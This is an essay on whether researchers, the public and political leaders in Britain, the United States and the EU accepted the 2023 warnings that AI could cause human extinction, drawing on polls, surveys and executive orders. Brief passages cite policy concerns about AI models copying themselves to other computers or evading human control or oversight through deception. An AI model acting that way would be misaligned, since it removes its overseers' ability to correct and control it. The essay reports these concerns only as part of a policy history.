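Scientists and engineers were not impressed. Many papers defined AI by comparing it with human beings, as though the two were competing. Some assumed that machines would become conscious without explaining how better performance could produce consciousness. Others gave figures for risks that nobody knew how to calculate. One paper, for example, estimated that language agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses seem precise. Several papers supported their timelines by citing an earlier AI Impacts survey, so experts' hunches were being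 used as evidence in papers that other experts might read.

The most serious omission was that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on in practice, including chips, data centres, investment and politics. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception. He argued that improvements in AI would eventually run into limits on resources and the laws of physics. Bareis and colleagues recommend starting from such constraints and working forward, rather than from the worst outcome imaginable.

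The review is good evidence about the papers it covers, but its scope is narrow. It excludes the books, blogs and unreviewed papers that, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, dominate this debate, so it may omit some of the best arguments along with many of the worst. The search terms also favoured papers that used phrases such as "human extinction" and would have missed technical studies of AI behaviour that did not use them. Finding poor arguments for a danger also does not show that the danger is absent.

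The date of the review's search also matters. In 2024 it was still easy to call an accelerating loop of AI systems building better AI systems pure speculation. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, observes that companies have since begun to pursue it and that current systems' abilities make it seem plausible. But he also argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how it is likely to turn out.

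### Consensus or a few famous names?

In 2023, the scientific audience was worried and divided over remedies, and it lacked good theory. Political leaders took up the warnings without waiting for scientists to agree. Grace and colleagues did not publish their results until January 2024, after the main official responses. The results for 2022 were available but showed the same disagreement.

By Wertman and Kaunert's definitions, AI researchers as a body were neither a legal audience nor a political one. No law required their consent, and leaders did not behave as though they needed it, so neither LeCun nor *Nature* could veto a summit.

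The warnings may still have needed a few eminent supporters to be respectable, though that takes much less support than a consensus. Bareis and colleagues think that well-known scientists gave the warnings considerable legitimacy and media attention. A European Commission president probably would not have read out a sentence about extinction if no scientists had signed it. Grace makes a similar case for her survey in the FAQ, arguing that people had often assumed nobody who worked in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses from researchers were enough to show this was false.

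The amount of scientific support a measure needs probably depends on the measure. A politician who holds a conference or funds research loses little if the scientists turn out to be wrong. A moratorium would have cost companies a great deal, and they could have called many respected researchers to testify against it. Division among scientists may therefore have mattered more to the measures governments never tried than to those they adopted.

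On Salter's first question, AI remained part of a wider debate among scientists and engineers, since researchers were still arguing about whether extinction deserved so much attention. The answer to the second, whether they accepted the threat as existential, is a qualified yes. More than half of the researchers surveyed gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance, but many of them would have done so before the warnings. On the third, whether they accepted the proposed solutions, they endorsed more safety research but not a general slowdown, and AI Impacts did not ask them about licensing. The fourth, whether they granted new powers, hardly applies because scientists had no public powers to grant. Engineers did have the private power to stop building the systems they worked on, but the leading laboratories carried on in 2023.

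## Did the public accept the warnings?

In July 2023, 70% of American voters in one poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That autumn, when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 mentioned technology of any kind. These results are compatible because people can agree with a pollster's statement about an issue they wouldn't raise themselves. People name only a few issues unprompted, and fewer still lead them to contact a representative or change their vote. A poll showing that people agree with a warning is therefore not enough to show that they consider it important or will act on it.

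### Agreeing with a sentence

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, announced the 70% figure in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov polled 1,001 voters for AIPI seven weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and used the statement's wording. In the same poll, 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

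AIPI is an advocacy group that said at its launch it would "gauge and shape public opinion" and put pressure on lawmakers. YouGov's fieldwork may have been sound, but whoever commissions a poll can choose the questions, and on this subject the wording matters a lot. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, includes several examples. AIPI found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. When the research company Public First also let people choose to continue at about the same pace, only 33% wanted to go slower. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. AI Impacts thought the public's true estimate must be well below 15%, because the public considered several other dangers greater.

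The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a broader poll, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Between 9 and 13 October 2023, Deltapoll asked about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries whether they agreed with nearly the same sentence. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. The United States was one of the nine, so American agreement was at most 56%, at least 14 points lower than in AIPI's poll. AIPI polled voters rather than all adults, which might explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

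No more than 13% of people in any country disagreed with the sentence. In every country, at least three in ten took neither side or did not know. The British government was about to host a summit on AI safety and had its own reasons to welcome public concern, but these results suggest that the public was mildly favourable and often had no firm opinion.

### Did people become more worried?

To tell whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, we need answers to the same question from before and after them. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November, the figures were 18% and 25%. The share who were not very or not at all concerned rose from 40% to 47%.

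The April poll is an imperfect baseline because the Future of Life Institute had published its letter twelve days earlier. But the poll came before Altman's testimony, the extinction statement and all the main official responses, and Americans were no more worried after these events. YouGov reported that in April, more Americans were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI.

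The share of Britons who saw AI as a likely cause of human extinction clearly rose, though the reason is uncertain. Since 2016, YouGov had been asking Britons to pick up to three likely causes. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase …* (2023), published in June, 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022. No other cause was chosen more often than before. Both the warnings and the release of ChatGPT came in the 15 months between the two polls, so the increase might have happened without any open letter. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%, followed by climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten, so many people had apparently come to see AI as a more likely cause of extinction without thinking extinction was any closer.

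A second British series covers May to November 2023 more closely. In May, 17% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, and 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs. During the Bletchley summit in November, the figures were 18% and 50%. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that answers to every question in the survey had stayed much the same over those six months, which included nearly every event that historians of the subject would regard as a turning point.

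### How much did it matter to them?

Gallup's question about the most important problem is open-ended, so people have to think of an answer themselves. The category for advances in computers and technology got less than 0.5% in September and December 2023 (Gallup, 2024). Nobody in the sample mentioned it in October or November, when Biden signed his executive order and Sunak held his summit. The most common answers in those two months were poor government, the economy, inflation and immigration.

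This is a hard test to pass. In the same two months, only 2% or 3% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change, though governments have large policies on all three. AI's low score means that a politician who ignored it in 2023 had little to fear from voters, but people may still support a policy on an issue that scores low, and politicians may still act on it.

People ranked AI higher when pollsters reminded them of it. In June 2023, 64% of Britons thought the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than the year before. That put AI level with volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%) and just above meteorites (62%). It remained well below nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%), the dangers with which the Center for AI Safety had compared it.

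News coverage may be part of the reason. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI. About half (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, such as unemployment and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. The sample left out articles behind paywalls, and the count gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside. Still, readers of AI news in those years saw much more about jobs and fake videos than about extinction.

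### Do the warnings distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

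People who read the existential headlines rated AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster slightly higher, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with 4,800 new people.

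This is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that people who worry about extinction stop caring about discrimination or jobs. It does not fully answer Bareis and colleagues, who were also concerned with institutions. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a legislature can find time to act on both. The evidence is also limited because participants answered immediately after reading, in 2024, when even the control group had lived through a year of warnings.

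Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but, oddly, expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. If they had pictured the death of everyone on Earth, they would surely have rated its impact far above that of misinformation or unemployment. Some people who tell pollsters that they worry about extinction from AI may therefore mean something milder, such as a very bad upheaval.

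A longer argument may have a larger effect than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 Harvard survey, covered an event with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from a Harvard physicist for 35 and then took questions. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it, and agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%.

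Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The evidence is weak because the audience had chosen to come, about half of those present are missing from the results, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the report on his own talk. In any case, hardly anyone in 2023 heard an hour of argument about AI risk, and most people saw only the headlines.

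### Who moved first?

Political scientists use the term *agenda-setting* to describe how news coverage influences which issues people think about, rather than what they think about them. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied who led the AI debate in Sweden. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces on AI from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were actually about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in business 15 and politicians 14.

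Only 11 of the pieces warned mainly of long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight, people in industry wrote one, and the two groups wrote two together. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of them, but one mathematician wrote four. One piece, from 18 February 2023, accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. This was more than a month before the Future of Life Institute's letter, so the argument had reached Swedish newspapers before the international campaign began.

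Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate and that politicians were fairly quiet. This matters because Swedish parties have traditionally told voters what to think about unfamiliar technical questions. They cite earlier research which found that Swedish voters followed their parties on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. Because the parties were silent about long-term risk, voters had no party position to follow.

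The study has no data on public opinion, so it cannot show whether the public moved after the academics or not at all. Opinion pages are also an unusual source, because editors choose who appears there and professors get in more easily than most people. But the order fits events in Britain and the United States, where scientists and company heads spoke first, newspapers reported what they said, and political leaders responded within days or weeks, while the polls hardly moved. There is no evidence in the record that voters raised the alarm and politicians followed.

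### Demand, permission or nothing?

The public can affect a policy by demanding it or by permitting it. There is very little evidence of public demand in 2023. Sunak met the heads of the AI companies before the extinction statement was public. After it came out, he said of people worried by such reports, "I want them to be reassured". A securitizing actor normally tries to alarm the public, but Sunak assumed that the Center for AI Safety had already done that, and he wanted to calm people.

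There is more evidence for permission. In a Deltapoll survey, 62% of Britons said they would support a government-backed institute to test powerful AI. Sunak announced such an institute on 26 October, and the government published the poll the next day. Ministers evidently liked having the figure, but they probably did not need it, since an institute that tests software costs voters little and was unlikely to provoke a backlash. The government had very little public trust to draw on, with only 14% of Britons confident at the time of the summit that British governments could regulate AI effectively.

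The pause is a better test, because the public seems to have liked it. AI Impacts lists American polls from 2023 in which 51% to 58% supported a pause on some kind of AI development or research and about a quarter opposed it. Even a legally enforced pause on advanced research had 49% in favour and 25% opposed. No government tried one. The public approved of both a testing institute and a pause, but governments adopted only the institute, the one powerful companies did not mind. Public approval may have made the institute slightly easier to announce, but it clearly could not produce a policy by itself.

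Balzacq held that securitizing actors try to persuade as broad an audience as possible, because they need moral support as well as a formal decision. Salter replied that many moves are aimed at a narrow audience and that the public may never hear of them. The warnings of 2023 were public, and anyone could sign the March letter online, which seems to favour Balzacq. But the warnings were meant mainly to persuade laboratories, senators and fellow experts, and they gave ordinary people little to do.

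The attempt to win broad support came later. AIPI launched in the summer, hoping to influence politicians with polls showing that slowing AI down was popular. Balzacq's account fits this stage well. Actors may begin with the few people who can act quickly, and turn to the public when they want something those people are reluctant to give. This would also explain why the public mattered so little to the first official responses, which asked leaders for almost nothing they were reluctant to give.

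The public also does not seem to have been a political audience in Wertman and Kaunert's (2023) sense, since nobody delayed a summit or an executive order to wait for its support.

### From opinion to action

Since 2023, campaigners have tried to find out why widespread agreement led to little activity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in the United States and elsewhere rarely searched online for "AI extinction", even after the statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

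An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

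The method produces a ranking, so it shows that extinction was less persuasive than unemployment, but extinction may still have persuaded some people. People also only said what they thought would move them. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public against AI risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

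They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test these explanations, and nuclear war is hard to reconcile with them. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas, seems to have affected both opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of other cities. If they are right, the Center for AI Safety's comparison with nuclear war was weak because it could not help people picture the danger from AI as they could already picture nuclear war.

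After three years of rapid progress in AI, Gallup's polling still does not show it to be a leading national concern. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% of Americans named technology at any point between March and September 2026, while 30% named poor government in September. Yet AI was a prominent issue in that November's midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in *Transformer*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

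Those campaigns raised much the same issues that had done best in the message test. Voters may have helped make strict AI laws more likely, but mostly for reasons the extinction statement did not mention. A politician who limits AI to protect children has not accepted the Center for AI Safety's securitizing move, even if the resulting law also makes a catastrophe less likely.

If acceptance means that most people believed in an existential threat, the public came close in 2023 but did not clearly accept the warnings. In the nine-country poll, agreement with the extinction statement was above half in some countries and below half in others, and the experiments suggest that some people who agreed were not thinking of literal extinction. The proposed remedies were more popular. Majorities in every country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, and more Americans supported a pause than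 opposed it, so the public was keener on slowing down than the researchers were. The issue remained part of ordinary debate. Most people did not talk about it much, and when it came up in an election it was one subject among many. The public can grant new powers only through a vote, and neither Britain nor the United States held a national election between the March letter and the Bletchley summit.

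## Did political leaders accept the warnings?

Unlike the public, political leaders could act on the warnings without waiting for an election. Rishi Sunak repeated the extinction warning but declined to legislate. Joe Biden imposed new duties on AI companies but said much less about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning aloud in the European Parliament and urged members to finish a law that the Commission had proposed in 2021. The dates matter in all three cases because a policy adopted before a warning cannot have been a response to it.

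### Sunak before and after the extinction statement

Sunak's government announced its AI taskforce before either of the main open letters was published. It first set out the plan in the Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper of 13 March 2023, nine days before the Future of Life Institute's letter. Ministers announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, 36 days before the extinction statement.

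The UK Government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mainly about growth. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to use them in public services. The release presented safety mostly as a way to encourage adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said it would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to use the technology.

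The taskforce's job had changed by 18 June, when the UK Government published *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, the new chair, was to concentrate on safety research before an international summit in the autumn. The taskforce still had £100 million.

This change of purpose suggests that somebody persuaded the government of something that spring. The change had begun by 24 May, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), already gave the taskforce the job of advancing "approaches to AI safety". The Center for AI Safety published its sentence six days later, so the sentence cannot have started the change, although the March letter might have.

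The joint statement also says that Sunak and the company heads discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and newspapers noticed the word "existential". The quotation lists topics from a meeting, so it does not establish that Sunak believed in existential threats, although his officials could easily have left the phrase out.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the declaration was not yet public. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported it on 30 May, naming the three men among more than 350 signatories. Somebody may have shown Sunak the text early, since the organizers had to collect signatures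 before they published it, or TIME's two unnamed sources may have confused this meeting with a later conversation.

TIME adds that Sunak invited the three men to a summit Britain was planning for November. If that detail is accurate, he had also decided on the summit before the statement came out.

Sunak also heard the warning from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency and was advising him on the taskforce. TIME describes Clifford as on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He thought he could connect them with the government, which had established ways of talking to other governments but not to OpenAI. In early June, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), Clifford warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans".

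Sunak used the extinction statement from the day it came out, when he told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Eight days later he announced the summit, and the UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning of the week before. In Washington that day he said that AI's "creators themselves" had compared its risks with nuclear war and pandemics, but that he did not want to scare people.

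The public statement therefore probably helped Sunak explain a decision he had largely made more than it changed his mind. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who was leading its work on AI, credited the March letter. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), he said that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" before the letter appeared. Tudorache was promoting a rival approach and had reason to criticize the British one, but his dates fit the documents fairly well. The private conversations took place in the same weeks as the letter, however, so the dates do not separate their effects.

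### Too soon for a law

Sunak (2023) gave his fullest account of the danger in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October. He warned that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He then quoted the extinction statement in full. He told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to take the warning seriously "and to act", because so many of AI's own developers had given it.

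That is a cautious acceptance of an existential threat. He thought the danger was unlikely but serious enough that governments should act, though not yet by passing laws. Britain's answer, he said, was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation as a matter of principle, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

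There is a reasonable case for this, because a government should probably study a technology it does not understand before restricting it, and Sunak had more money for that than most. But in the same speech he said that AI was developing at breathtaking speed and that the companies should not mark their own homework. Both points support making the tests compulsory, but he left them voluntary. Tudorache said that it made no sense to talk of a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". This was unfair to the institute, but he was right that the government had not acted through law.

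The day before the speech, the government published a discussion paper that described the stakes rather differently. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes the paper's view that "the overarching risk is a loss of trust" in AI, which would permanently deny people its benefits. On that view, a catastrophe would be bad partly because it would put people off AI. Officials who had fully accepted the Center for AI Safety's securitizing move would be unlikely to have ranked the dangers this way.

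Some critics doubted that Sunak meant what he said. They told ITPro Today that he was courting technology companies while the economy was weak and his party was unpopular. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said instead that Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) thought the summit looked like a bid for a legacy by a prime minister with perhaps a year left in office. But Gill thought Sunak should also "be taken at his word", because a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes, a view the polls support.

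By October Sunak was trying to persuade other governments. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted the countries coming to Bletchley to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, since the declaration referred to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He had been part of the audience in May and was now a securitizing actor, an example of what Wertman and Kaunert call positional duality.

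Other governments accepted the wording more readily than the idea of a common cause. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, told the summit that countries had to work together but that "we will compete as nations" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The United States announced its own safety institute during the summit.

### Who reached Biden?

Biden heard about AI from many more people, and they did not all warn him about the same thing. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had asked Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, to develop the administration's AI strategy. That spring Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, he was starting to think that Americans were not worried enough.

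In early May Biden joined a White House meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Fox News reported that he told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The White House list of attendees includes the director of the National Economic Council and the president's domestic policy adviser as well as the national security adviser, which suggests that officials did not regard AI as mainly a question of survival.

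Biden came closest to repeating the extinction warning on 1 June, two days after its publication, in a speech to Air Force Academy graduates. He said he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning", as the Washington Examiner (2023) reported. He described their fear without saying whether he shared it, then added that there was a lot to deal with.

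Three weeks later he met more experts in San Francisco. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) recalled an earlier discussion with his science advisers and said that he had called in the company heads to stress their responsibilities. He also talked to Barack Obama by telephone in June, and Obama then advised Biden's staff on the executive order, according to TheBlaze's summary of an NBC News report.

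Reed's own account of what impressed the president is more mundane. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, quote him as saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of somebody's voice into an entire fake conversation. He worried that older people would fall for calls faked this way. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media, and he did not want to repeat the mistake.

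The exception was a film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which Biden watched at Camp David. In it, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who was there, said that if Biden had not been concerned already, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden's staff were already working on the order when the film reached cinemas in July, so the film's influence is easy to overstate.

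Meanwhile, unions and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harm that AI was already causing. Boak and O'Brien describe Biden letting one such meeting run over, telling advocates to take as long as they needed. So the White House was the audience for at least two campaigns, which disagreed about what the problem was. Biden issued a long order that could satisfy both.

### Promises that only the companies could make

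On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outside experts test their systems before release and to protect their unreleased model *weights*, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone trying to copy a model would need its weights.

The White House, earlier an audience for the warnings, was now trying to persuade the companies. Because the commitments were voluntary, each company could veto its own part. That made the companies the decisive audience in Balzacq's sense, and it helps explain why the list of commitments contained nothing like a pause.

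The companies could make the promises without agreeing about the danger. Meta, where LeCun had dismissed the fear of extinction, made the same promises as the companies whose leaders had signed the statement. A company might also agree because the promises required little of it, or because it hoped to influence the rules it had good reason to expect. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), published the same day, Reed said that the government would "have to do a lot more" and that he thought the companies recognized this. The White House also confirmed that it was preparing an executive order.

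Sunak depended on the companies in the same way. He had obtained a promise of "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had worked out what that meant. British officials asked for the models' weights. When the companies refused, the officials gave up and privately admitted that they should not have asked. TIME's account makes it fairly clear that the companies had the stronger position. Sunak could invite them to Downing Street, but he needed their goodwill to learn anything about their models.

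### Executive Order 14110

Biden went further on 30 October by issuing an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to the federal government. An executive order cannot create a new law, but it can use powers Congress has already granted. Biden's order relied on two older laws, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

He took the main power over AI companies from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help presidents direct industry for national defence. The government can also use it to demand information from companies. Under the order, published in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the commerce secretary had 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general model that could pose a serious risk to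 security or public health. The company had to report three things:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned the weights and how they were protected
- the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons or copy itself to other computers.

Until the commerce secretary set a better threshold, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of systems.

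Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report them too. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

Companies could exceed any of these numbers as long as they told the government. The rule on clusters resembled the March letter's request to track large pools of computing power, and the safety tests resembled some that Altman had suggested to the Senate. But Biden did not create a licensing agency, which would have needed an act of Congress, or ask anyone to pause.

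The other law was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a national emergency. Biden used it to seek rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. He told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that he was using these powers, but he did not need its approval.

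This was the closest any of the three leaderships came to emergency rule in 2023. Obama had declared the emergency in 2015 because of foreign hackers, and Biden extended it to AI, with the United States as the referent object.

The order gave little space to human survival. Biden gave three examples of what could make a model dangerous. It might help amateurs obtain weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber-attacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last is a version of the fear behind the extinction statement, and would probably not have appeared in a presidential document two years earlier. But the opening section, on the order's purpose, mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, and does not mention extinction.

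Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that "we can't move at a normal government pace". That is close to the Copenhagen School's idea of an issue too pressing for ordinary procedure, but most of the government's response followed ordinary procedure. Departments had between 90 days and a year to write guidance, commission studies and consult outsiders, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

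Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice-President Kamala Harris acknowledged in a London speech that AI could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Harris was stretching the word to cover the concerns of the civil rights groups, which made the warnings easier to agree with and much less specific. Under the standard for this audience, only her first remark counts towards acceptance.

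### Von der Leyen and a law already on its way

The public warnings reached von der Leyen, who quoted one. On 10 September, three days before her address to the European Parliament, she told other leaders it was "telling" that even AI's inventors wanted politicians to regulate it (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). She seems to have been struck more by who was talking about extinction than by the prospect of it.

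In her State of the Union address on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) introduced the extinction statement as an example of "very real threats" from AI. Unlike Sunak, she did not reassure people that they could sleep soundly or mention that some experts disagreed. Her endorsement was the least hedged of the three, judging by the words alone.

Her proposals were much milder. She asked Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, but she had promised AI legislation before taking office in 2019, long before the warnings. She called for a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Sunak proposed a very similar panel six weeks later. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models, which supporters of a pause would not have welcomed.

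This looks like the meeting of streams that Léonard and Kaunert borrowed from Kingdon. Von der Leyen already had a solution, and the extinction statement gave her a more dramatic problem to attach it to, which may have helped her argue for speed. But the Commission can propose European laws, not pass them, so even a persuaded president could do little alone.

### What the next president kept

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, just under fifteen months after it was issued. *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cites section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's measures.

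To revoke Biden's executive order, Trump did not have to show that AI was safe or persuade anyone who had supported the order. Its legal audience, in Wertman and Kaunert's sense, was the president, and voters had replaced the president. Biden had been able to act quickly because he needed nobody else's formal consent, but for the same reason he could not protect the order from a successor. A statute would have taken much longer to pass, and Congress might not have passed one at all, but Trump could not have repealed it on his own.

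Sunak's policy lasted better. He lost the July 2024 election, but Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute. There was little to repeal, and an organization that tests software attracts less opposition than a law does.

### National security in 2026

Trump later adopted some of the same measures. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified.

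As in July 2023, the companies were part of the audience, and they affected the policy because they could refuse it. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days' access, according to Defense One (2026), and the White House dropped a proposed version after industry complained of overregulation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also reported that the White House had called off a signing in May. The final text rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

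The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. Trump's order describes a narrower threat, though. Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking and the evasion of human control, while Trump's officials were to set their threshold by "advanced cyber capabilities" alone. Trump promises to confront threats "to our country", and his order doesn't mention extinction or systems escaping control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the aims as stronger cybersecurity, safer infrastructure and American leadership in AI.

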